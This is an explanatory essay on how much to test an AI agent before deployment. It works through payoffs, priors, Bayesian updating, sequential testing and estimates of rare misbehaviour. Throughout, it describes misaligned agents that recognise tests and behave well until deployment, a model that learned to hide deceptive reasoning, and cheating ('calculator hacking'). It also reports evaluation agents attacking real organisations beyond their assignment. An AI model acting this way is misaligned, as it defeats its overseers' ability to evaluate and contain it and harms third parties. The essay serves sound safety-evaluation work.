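# How much to test an AI agent before deployment when its preferences and patience are unknown

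## The decision, its payoffs and what testing costs

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands and tries another approach when something fails. Before selling an agent or using it internally, a developer normally tests it on a set of trial tasks. Some measure what the agent can do, such as whether it could break into a protected network. Others test what the agent tends to do when it has a choice, and whether that is what the developer wants.

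How much testing is enough depends on time and money as well as safety, because each further test takes both time and money and may not change the decision. The amount is hard to set because the developer cannot observe the agent's preferences directly and does not know how long an agent with the wrong preferences would behave well before acting on them. Economics and statistics have tools for each part of this problem, but no published model appears to combine the expense of testing, unknown preferences and unknown patience. A developer who wants to set a testing budget therefore has to combine these tools itself.

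### Deploy, hold back or test again

At each moment before release, the developer can deploy the agent, hold it back, or pay for another test and face the same choice with one more result. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analysed a simpler version in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI system, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to deploy a second copy. If the evaluator does not deploy, both sides get 0. In deployment, a misaligned system gets 1 for taking the action it prefers, and the evaluator gets 1 or −1 depending on what the system does. The model is only a sketch and leaves out the cost of testing, which Kovařík and colleagues say more realistic models should include.

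Game theorists call a player's private preferences its type. In the simplest models, an agent has one of two types: aligned, meaning it wants what the developer wants, or misaligned, meaning it prefers some action the developer does not want (the "bad act"). These terms apply to any system that behaves as if it had preferences and reasoned about them, whether or not it has an inner life, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. The prior, written π, is the probability the developer assigns to the agent being misaligned before any testing.

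Suppose a company has a coding agent ready for release. Deploying it is worth +100 if the agent is aligned. If it is misaligned it will commit the bad act once deployed, and deploying it is worth −400. Holding back is worth 0 either way, and π is 10%. These figures, and the sums that follow from them, are illustrative and come from no published source. Deploying without any test is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

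Suppose deployment gains 100 if it goes well and loses 400 if it goes badly, which happens with probability π, while holding back is worth 0. Deploying untested is then worth 100 − 500π on average, which is positive as long as π is below 20%. If π is 10%, deploying untested is worth 50, so it beats holding back.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can be reasonable to delegate to an imperfectly aligned agent, which helps explain how a known one-in-ten chance of misalignment could be acceptable. It gives the example of people who hand their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence makes up for the difference in aims. The paper proves that a person willing to hand over every kind of decision must see the agent as nearly perfectly aligned. For a particular kind of task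 the requirement is much weaker, and an expected-value calculation can favour a capable agent with somewhat different values. The framework also accounts for what it calls reach, which is missing from the running example. A more capable agent has options that its principal lacks, so it meets different problems. The −400 therefore depends on both the agent and its deployment, and the same agent with fewer permissions might put only 50 at risk.

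### What information is worth

Suppose the company could learn the agent's type for certain before deciding. Nine times in ten it would deploy and get 100, and one time in ten it would hold back and get 0, so its expected payoff would be 90, which is 40 more than from deploying untested. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information. If these payoffs are right, no set of tests can be worth more than 40. The gain equals the one-in-ten chance of misalignment times the loss of 400 that the company would avoid by knowing the type.

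Real tests give partial knowledge, which Bayes' rule combines with a prior. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of misalignment after a result equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of that result from a misaligned agent and divided by its probability from an aligned one. If π is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9. Suppose a misaligned agent commits the bad act in a test half the time and an aligned agent never does. A bad act then proves the agent is misaligned, while a clean result halves the odds to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5.3%.

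The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before, not counting the cost of the test. The test just described catches a misaligned agent in 5% of all cases and saves 400 each time, so its value of information is 20.

A small change in the test can make it worthless. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an aligned system sometimes makes mistakes, and that an evaluator may attribute a misaligned system's harm to something else. Suppose an aligned agent also fails the test by mistake 30% of the time. A failure then raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to only 15.6%, and a pass lowers it to 7.4%. Both are under 20%, so the company deploys either way and the test is worth nothing, even though the result changes the company's estimate. Two such tests together are worth a little, about 1.9, if their results are independent, because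 two failures raise the probability to 23.6%, which is enough to hold the agent back. A developer who cannot name a result that would stop the release has no decision-theoretic reason to pay for the test, though it may have other reasons, such as reassuring customers.

The ceiling of 40 assumes that a company that catches a misaligned agent is left with nothing, which may be too pessimistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a routine in which developers test, fix what they find and test again before they decide. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, found that an early variant of OpenAI's model, with the outer safety filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in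 a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. If a similar repair turned a misaligned agent into one worth 60 after costs, perfect information in the running example would be worth 46 instead of 40.

That increase is modest, and there are reasons not to count on it. SecureBio was checking a safeguard against misuse by people, which is easier to inspect than an agent's own preferences. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for visibly deceptive reasoning learned to hide the reasoning but kept the behaviour. A repair that only teaches the agent to pass the test leaves the −400 in place and removes the warning the test would have given.

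### Payoffs and priors are judgements

There is no record of past agents with known types to estimate π from. Kovařík and colleagues use 50% in their worked example for convenience. Informed people disagree about how worried to be. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve some distant goal, which would support a low π. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article, thinks models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, a clean record should lower π by less than it seems to.

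With the payoffs fixed, the decision varies with the prior as follows.

| Prior π | Worth of deploying untested | Better choice without a test | Worth of knowing the type for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +75 | Deploy | 20 |
| 10% | +50 | Deploy | 40 |
| 20% | 0 | Either | 80 |
| 30% | −50 | Hold back | 70 |

When the chance that the agent is bad is above 20%, the company would hold it back without a test, so the purpose of testing becomes to identify a good agent that would otherwise not be deployed. At 30%, perfect information is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Information is worth most at the 20% break-even point, where the company is least sure whether to deploy. It is worth little to a company that is nearly sure either way, even if it is sure for bad reasons.

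The break-even point depends on the payoffs. It is G / (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from a bad act. If the loss is 900 instead of 400, the company should deploy untested only if the chance of a bad act is below 10%. With a loss of 4,000, the threshold is about 2.4%. Holding back may also bring a loss, for instance if customers turn to a competitor's worse product. If that loss is 30 and L is 400, the break-even point rises from 20% to 26%.

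The decision depends heavily on whose losses are counted. Suppose half of the 400 falls on outsiders and the company ignores that half. Its break-even point is then 33%, so at π = 30% it deploys for an expected gain of 10, while the expected result for everyone, including the company, is a loss of 50. For now the company largely decides this for itself. NPR reports that no law requires third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it.

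This leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning, since lowering the prior π from 25% to 15% changes the decision from "hold back" to "deploy". A sensible precaution is to calculate the break-even value of π first, and only then ask whether anyone can honestly defend a prior on the side that favors the decision they want.

### Patience and delay

A payoff next month is usually worth less than the same payoff today. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later, so a payoff *n* periods away gets the weight δⁿ. A patient agent has a δ near 1. If one period is a working day, an agent with δ = 0.9 gives a payoff 20 days away about 12% of its full weight, and an agent with δ = 0.99 gives it about 82%. The impatient agent therefore has a reason to commit the bad act early, perhaps during a test, while the patient one can behave well for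 a month first. A developer who does not know δ cannot tell which agent it is testing, and the two may look the same on the first day.

The developer also discounts future payoffs. Suppose that each working day of delay reduces the value of a release by 1%, because competitors catch up and the model ages. A perfect test that takes 20 working days then yields 90 × 0.82, or about 74, against 50 for deploying at once. The delay cuts the test's value from 40 to about 24, before counting what the company pays to run it. If the test takes more than about 58 working days, it yields less than deploying at once.

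One per cent a day is a guess, but the pace of releases makes it plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model at the time, is dated September 3, 2026. According to SecureBio, OpenAI publicly released the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 75 days later. Four weeks of testing would have taken up more than a third of that interval.

### Compute, staff and realism

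Running an agent through standard tasks is fairly cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, just under $2 a trial. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in fees for one agent on eight of that project's benchmarks. Long tasks with expensive models cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass over a common software-engineering benchmark and more than $2,200 for a harder one. *ResearchGym* (2026) puts the cost of a set of AI research tasks at over $300 in fees and perhaps another $360 for hardware.

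Whether such sums matter depends on the size of the firm. If one unit in the running example is $1 million, the full $40,000 is 0.04 units, while delaying a release worth 50 units by one day costs 0.5 units, or $500,000. For a small firm with a unit of $10,000, the same $40,000 is 4 units, a tenth of the most that testing could be worth.

These are also prices for measuring skill. *EarlyEval* saves money by predicting a run's outcome and stopping the run early, which makes sense when testing whether the agent will solve the task. Stopping early would be risky when testing for bad acts, because a patient agent may wait until late in the run to commit one.

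Staff time is easier to overlook. Kapoor and colleagues write that, before their shared software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Someone also has to read the records of what the agents did. The team used a language model to help read them and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. They also found, after paying for expensive runs, that leaked data had spoiled one agent's results. Scores alone would not have revealed these problems, so the cost of a test should include the staff time spent reading the records.

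Outside evaluators add to the developer's work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe two burdens in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*: staff must oversee the evaluators, and safeguards must keep trade secrets from leaking. They think methods from other industries, such as a single liaison officer, can keep both manageable.

Realism is the hardest part of testing to price. If a strategic agent can tell a test from deployment and cares only about deployment, its good behaviour in the test doesn't predict what it will do later. A convincing test needs realistic data and surroundings, and it can stop being convincing once it is public. Kovařík and colleagues warn that models train on so much of the internet that they may recognise any benchmark that has been public for long. Developers respond with private tests and material from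 real work. OpenAI assessed the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra with public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. The OpenAI system card also lists a simulation of deployment based on the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Only a company with a busy product has such traffic. Dollar figures for realistic testing are hard to find, and the $800 benchmark is not a sound substitute for them.

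### How long evaluations take

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3 for only days. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, repeated the same story, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence, which came from people involved in the tests. OpenAI did not accept that less time meant worse testing. It pointed to gains from automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He may have a point, since software that runs hundreds of trials at once turns weeks into hours, but it does much less to shorten the time people need to design a new test or understand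 a strange result.

The time outside evaluators get is better documented. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. SecureBio could test pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. NPR found that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit but then got four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

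The most recent case is better, as SecureBio had nearly three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It received the model on October 26, 2026, reported first findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. However, the launch candidates arrived only on November 6. Charnock and colleagues mention this drawback of long evaluations in general, since the model may change so much during testing that the evaluators have examined something other than the product.

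Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. That is a serious limit when the worry is an agent that behaves well on familiar tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum testing period before a company may use a new model even internally, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90, partly because some problems in more capable models are harder to find quickly. Ninety calendar days is about 64 working days. The company in the running example loses 1% a day, so it would lose more by waiting that long than it would gain even from perfect knowledge. A legislator could reasonably still consider the wait worthwhile, because a legislator would count the losses to outsiders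 that the company leaves out.

### Harm done by the test itself

A test that gives an agent enough freedom to misbehave can also let it do real harm. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

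On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest evaluation, so a developer that calculates the cost of a test on the day it ends may get it wrong.

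METR thought the attack seemed to come mainly from the agents' effort to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. If so, an agent can cause harm during a test without having a lasting hostile aim, and the developer in the running example should allow for such harm even when π is low.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, observed similar behaviour in simulated tests, where it could do no damage. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

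The testing budget should therefore include containment. If a test is certain to draw out the bad act from a misaligned agent, but the barriers around the test fail one time in ten, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 400 = 4. This reduces the value of the otherwise perfect test from 40 to 36. If the barriers fail half the time, the value falls to 20. Better barriers require money and staff. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before internal use. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, because the lack of any route to the outside world gives the agent a clue that nothing is at stake.

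Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation but still suffered some of the losses it caused. A developer that ignores such losses will be too willing to run dangerous tests. If it also leaves harm to outsiders out of the −400, it will be too willing to deploy without testing at all.

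## How many tests to run if the agent does not react to them

An agent is easiest to test if it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Suppose a misaligned coding agent commits the bad act in each test with a fixed probability d, regardless of earlier results, and an aligned agent never commits it. An agent that recognises tests and adjusts to them needs a different analysis.

Here, d is 1% and the full cost of one more test is 0.05, which is $500 if a unit in the running example is $10,000. The prior is still 10%, so the company would deploy if it could not test. These figures and the calculations based on them are again illustrative.

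### The value of a batch

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the standard method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Before taking a sample, the decision-maker lists the results it could produce, finds the best decision after each one, and averages the payoffs, weighted by how likely each result is. The sample's value of information is this average minus the expected payoff of deciding at once. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard applied similar reasoning to a company bidding for a contract and showed that the value of learning two facts together can differ from the sum of their separate values. The company testing the agent should therefore value a batch of tests as a whole.

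A misaligned agent gets through n tests without a bad act with probability 0.99ⁿ. If no bad act appears, the probability of misalignment drops below 10% and the company deploys, as it would have done anyway. If one appears, the company holds the agent back and avoids a loss of 400. The value of the batch is therefore

0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × 400 = 40(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The first hundred tests are worth 25.4. A second hundred adds only 9.3, because most misaligned agents would already have failed. The nth test adds 0.4 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, so each test adds 1% less than the one before. The company should keep adding tests as long as the next one adds at least its cost of 0.05. This holds while 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ is at least one eighth, which is true up to the 207th test. A batch of 207 is worth 35.0 and costs 10.35, for a net gain of 24.7.

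### Stopping at the first bad act

A company that runs its tests one at a time may not need to run them all. Abraham Wald developed sequential testing during the Second World War, partly to inspect munitions with fewer trials, and described it in *Sequential Analysis* (1947). After each observation, the inspector compares how probable the results so far are under two rival hypotheses, and stops once the ratio of the two probabilities is high or low enough. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), by Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick, derives the stopping points from a prior, the losses from a wrong decision and the cost of each observation.

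In the running example, a single bad act proves the agent is misaligned, so the company only has to decide when to stop after a run of clean tests. Let P be the probability of misalignment given the record so far. The next test has a P × 1% chance of exposing the agent as misaligned, which would save 400, so its expected value is 4P. This covers the test's cost of 0.05 as long as P is at least 1.25%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misalignment after n clean tests are 0.99ⁿ to 9. P is still just above 1.25% after 216 clean tests and falls to 1.24% after 217, so the company then stops testing and deploys.

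The limit is ten tests higher when the company tests one at a time because a company that commits to a batch pays for test 208 even if an earlier test has exposed the agent. A company testing one at a time runs test 208 only if none of the first 207 exposed the agent, which happens about 91% of the time. Before testing starts, the expected cost of test 208 is therefore about 0.046 instead of 0.05, so a slightly smaller benefit justifies including it.

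Testing in sequence raises the net gain from 24.7 to 25.3. Nearly all of the improvement comes from stopping early when a bad act appears. The ten extra tests add only about 0.02, so the company has little reason to care whether the right number is 207 or 217. It may even prefer the batch, since it can run all 207 tests at the same time. If a day's delay costs 1% of a release worth 50, as assumed earlier, a delay of just over a day would cancel the advantage of testing in sequence.

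Either way, the company deploys with roughly a 1 in 80 chance that the agent is misaligned. Deploying a misaligned agent causes a loss of 400, so the expected loss is about 5. Further tests would reduce this expected loss by less than they cost.

### Rare bad acts

The right number of tests depends heavily on d, and it does not simply rise as bad acts become rarer.

| Chance of a bad act per test (d) | Best batch | Value | Cost | Net gain |
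|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 39.5 | 2.1 | 37.4 |
| 1% | 207 | 35.0 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| 0.3% | 292 | 23.4 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best number of tests peaks at about 294, when d is near 0.34%. When d is 0.1%, the first test is worth 0.04 and costs 0.05, so the company should run none and deploy based on the prior alone. This is because the tests are too weak to justify their cost, not because the agent is any safer.

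A developer in this position would do better to look for a test that provokes the bad act more often. Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, supposes that a skilled attempt to provoke harm succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to get the same evidence if those prompts triggered harm 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and half as often in an acceptable one. Kaur also warns that a long adaptive attack, in which an expert sends a hundred messages that each build on the last, should be counted as one trial rather than a hundred.

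### When the first 53 tests are worth nothing

If the prior probability of misalignment is 30% (odds of 3 to 7) instead of 10%, the company's default is to hold the agent back. Testing then helps only if a clean record brings the probability below the 20% break-even point (odds of 1 to 4). The probability is 20.1% after 53 clean tests and 19.9% after 54. A batch of 53 tests therefore has no value, because the company would hold the agent back whatever the results were.

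The 54th test raises the batch's value to 0.26, still far below its cost of 2.7. The smallest batch worth its cost has 58 tests. The best batch has 317 tests and a net gain of 49, twice what testing could achieve at a prior of 10%. A company that considered only whether the next test was worth its cost would never start testing and would miss this gain.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). Under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the expected payoff, because a slight shift in beliefs does not make a different decision noticeably better. The value of information can then rise at an increasing rate before it levels off. These conditions don't hold for the company with a prior of 10%, whose first test is worth 0.4, because even a weak test can produce a bad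 act, and one bad act is conclusive.

The 53 tests are still useful as the first part of a longer series. A company that starts with a probability of 30% and stops at the first bad act should be ready to run up to 351 tests, because it takes that many clean results to lower the probability to the same 1.25%. A trial of 50 tests makes sense only if the company is prepared to continue.

Kaur gives a formula for the least evidence that would justify deployment. Let L be how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to needlessly delay a safe one, and let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A clean test record must multiply those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. In the running example, L is 4 and the prior probability that the model is unsafe is 30%, so O is 3/7. The odds must then fall to 58% of their starting level, which takes 54 tests. For a regulator who considers an unsafe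 release a hundred times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, they must fall to 1%. If an acceptable model causes harm half as often as an unsafe one, Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe model's rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The formula leaves out the cost of testing, so it gives the minimum number of tests for a release and not the best number, which is 317 in the running example.

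### What a clean record rules out

Developers can also report a clean record as an upper bound on how often the agent misbehaves. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula to show that about 45 clean runs are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence. Kaur reports that 520 clean prompts give a 95% bound of 0.57%, and 2,100 give 0.14%.

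For the company's 217 clean tests, the bound is about 1.4%. This is a limit on the rate of bad acts per test, whereas the 1.24% at which the company stopped is the probability that the agent is misaligned. The bound is easier to agree on because it needs no prior, but without a prior it is not enough to decide whether to deploy. An agent within the bound could also do a lot of harm at scale. If it misbehaved at just under 1.4%, it could commit more than 130 bad acts in 10,000 uses.

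The bound assumes that tests are independent and resemble real work. Test-writers often produce many variants of one template, and an agent that passes one variant will probably pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of variants and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 217 tests carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. Kaur also points out that if the tests don't resemble real work, a clean record puts no limit on harm in deployment.

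When a bad act takes several steps, how much a test record can certify also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task divided into milestones, which evaluators test separately by starting the agent at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record certifies, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

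An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row. If each success has a small probability p, the agent's chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴. An agent that saves its progress can get its four successes at any time, so its chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, which grows much faster with B. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a milestone in deployment than it was in the test, which the tests do not check.

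### When the company does not know the rate

The calculation of 207 tests assumes that d is known. A company could instead describe its uncertainty about d with a Beta distribution, a standard way to model an unknown rate. With parameters 1 and 99, the distribution has a mean of 1%, but nearly two-thirds of misaligned agents fall below that rate and a few have much higher rates.

A misaligned agent then passes n tests with probability 99/(99 + n), which falls much more slowly than 0.99ⁿ. Agents that frequently misbehave tend to fail early, so most of those that remain rarely misbehave in tests. After 182 clean tests, the remaining misaligned agents misbehave in only about 0.35% of tests on average, and each further test is less likely to expose them.

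Being unsure of the rate slightly reduces how much the company should test here. The best batch falls from 207 tests to 182, and its net gain from 24.7 to 16.8. If the company stops at the first bad act, its limit falls from 217 tests to 192. The company should also be less confident after testing, since the probability of misalignment is still about 3.8% after a batch of 182.

These calculations assume a loss of 400 no matter how rarely the agent misbehaved in tests. That is reasonable if the agent needs only one good opportunity to cause that loss. If the harm instead came from many small acts, at the same rate as in testing, the remaining agents would be less dangerous and the company could stop testing sooner.

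### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A pass or a fail gives little information about behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring the probability that it would produce the unwanted output if someone asked it repeatedly. Even a query that a model almost always refuses usually has some chance of producing that output.

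Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in a small set of queries and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that near the top, this score should have a roughly linear relationship with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

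They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across their tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what an agent does with real tools. In all these experiments the small and large sets of queries came from the same source, so they have not tested the method on users who change their behaviour after release.

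Estimating d to within a factor of ten is good accuracy for such rare events, but it may not be enough to set a testing budget. In the running example, a d of 1% justifies 207 tests, while a d of 0.1% justifies none.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed for each query. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their experiments also show that asking only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave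 a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probabilities of still rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models and estimated only whether a particular word fragment would come next, which is far from predicting an agent's misconduct. Their most useful finding for a developer is that the best method depends on which error is worse. A method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalised underestimates heavily. The company has some reason to prefer overestimates too, since an underestimate could lead to a loss of 400 and an overestimate to a missed gain of 100.

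In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Across three releases, the predicted rates followed the actual rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though it did better on most of the behaviours whose rates had shifted substantially. Its largest error was for a form of cheating that the team calls calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

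A developer may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for stopping when the chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is small enough. The rule builds on I. J. Good's 1953 work on estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a species not yet on the list. On records of real coding sessions, bringing the chance of a new kind of failure below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, all reliably labelled. Using a cheaper automatic judge and checking only some of its verdicts cut the number of reliable labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

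At 0.05 each, 3,045 sessions would cost about 152, several times what perfect information is worth in the running example. The comparison is a little unfair because Li and colleagues counted every kind of failure, including ordinary coding mistakes. Still, under their rule the developer chooses the 10%, and the cost of testing should influence that choice.

### When aligned agents make mistakes

So far we have treated one bad act as proof of misalignment. Suppose instead that a misaligned agent still commits the bad act in 1% of tests, but an aligned agent does something indistinguishable from it in 0.2%. A failed test then multiplies the odds of misalignment by five instead of proving misalignment.

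Under the all-pass rule, the company deploys only if no test shows a bad act. Over 207 tests, about a third of aligned agents would fail at least once, and rejecting them reduces the value of the batch to 4.5, less than half its cost of 10.35. If the company instead deploys when there is at most one failure, the batch is worth 18.7. That covers the cost, but it is only a little over half of what the same tests were worth without mistakes.

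| Rule for a batch of 207 tests | Misaligned agents held back | Aligned agents held back | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back after one failure | 88% | 34% | 4.5 | −5.9 |
| Hold back after two failures | 61% | 7% | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Testing one at a time also becomes more complicated. If the first failure comes on test 100 or earlier, the probability of misalignment rises above 20% and the company should not deploy on that record. If it comes later, the earlier clean tests outweigh it. The company can keep testing in either case, but it now needs the two limits of Wald's method. It deploys if the probability of misalignment falls to the lower limit, gives up if it rises to the upper limit, and keeps testing in between.

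Considering only the value of the next test can again mislead the company. After 150 clean tests, the company would still deploy if the next test failed, so that test alone is worth nothing. But two failures in the next few tests would change its decision. To find the right limits, the company has to work backwards through longer sequences of tests, as Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick did.

Having someone read the record of each failure may help more than running more tests. If the reviewer can tell an honest mistake from a deliberate bad act, the false-alarm rate falls and the stricter rule becomes practical again. But the reviewer will excuse some bad acts if a misaligned agent can make them look like mistakes.

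A developer who sees mistakes may also be tempted to keep testing until the failure rate looks acceptable. An ordinary confidence bound can then be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. Statisticians have developed bounds that remain valid no matter when testing stops, though they are usually somewhat looser than a fixed batch would give. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the idea as a bet against a hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor is unlikely ever to win much, so large winnings at any time count as evidence against it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this to audits in which earlier results influence which test comes next.

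### A thousand clean tests

Kovařík and colleagues give an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it will then use 10,000 times. The company initially puts the probability that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, and assumes that a misaligned assistant has a 1% chance of writing insecure code on any task. The chance that such an assistant passes every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds of misalignment are therefore less than 1 in 20,000. If the assistant were misaligned, it would write insecure code about 100 times in the 10,000 uses.

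Kovařík and colleagues call this the naive safety case, and present it so that readers can examine its assumptions. With the running example's payoffs, a prior of 50% and a cost of 0.05 per test, the 1,000 tests would cost 50 and be worth 49.99, so they would use up the entire expected gain from the release. Running 368 tests would leave a net gain of about 27.

The odds also depend on knowing that the rate is 1%. If 1% is only the average of the Beta distribution used above, a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 tests about 9% of the time, and the odds of misalignment are about 1 to 11. That is much better than even odds but far worse than 1 in 20,000, and the difference comes entirely from uncertainty about a rate the company cannot observe directly. Honest mistakes are also a problem, because an aligned assistant that errs in 0.2% of tests would pass all 1,000 only 14% of the time.

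Kovařík and colleagues worry most about the assumption that the assistant's behaviour is fixed. A misaligned assistant that recognised the tests could write secure code in all 1,000, as an aligned one would, and the probability of misalignment would then still be 50%.

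## Which candidate models and test suites to examine first

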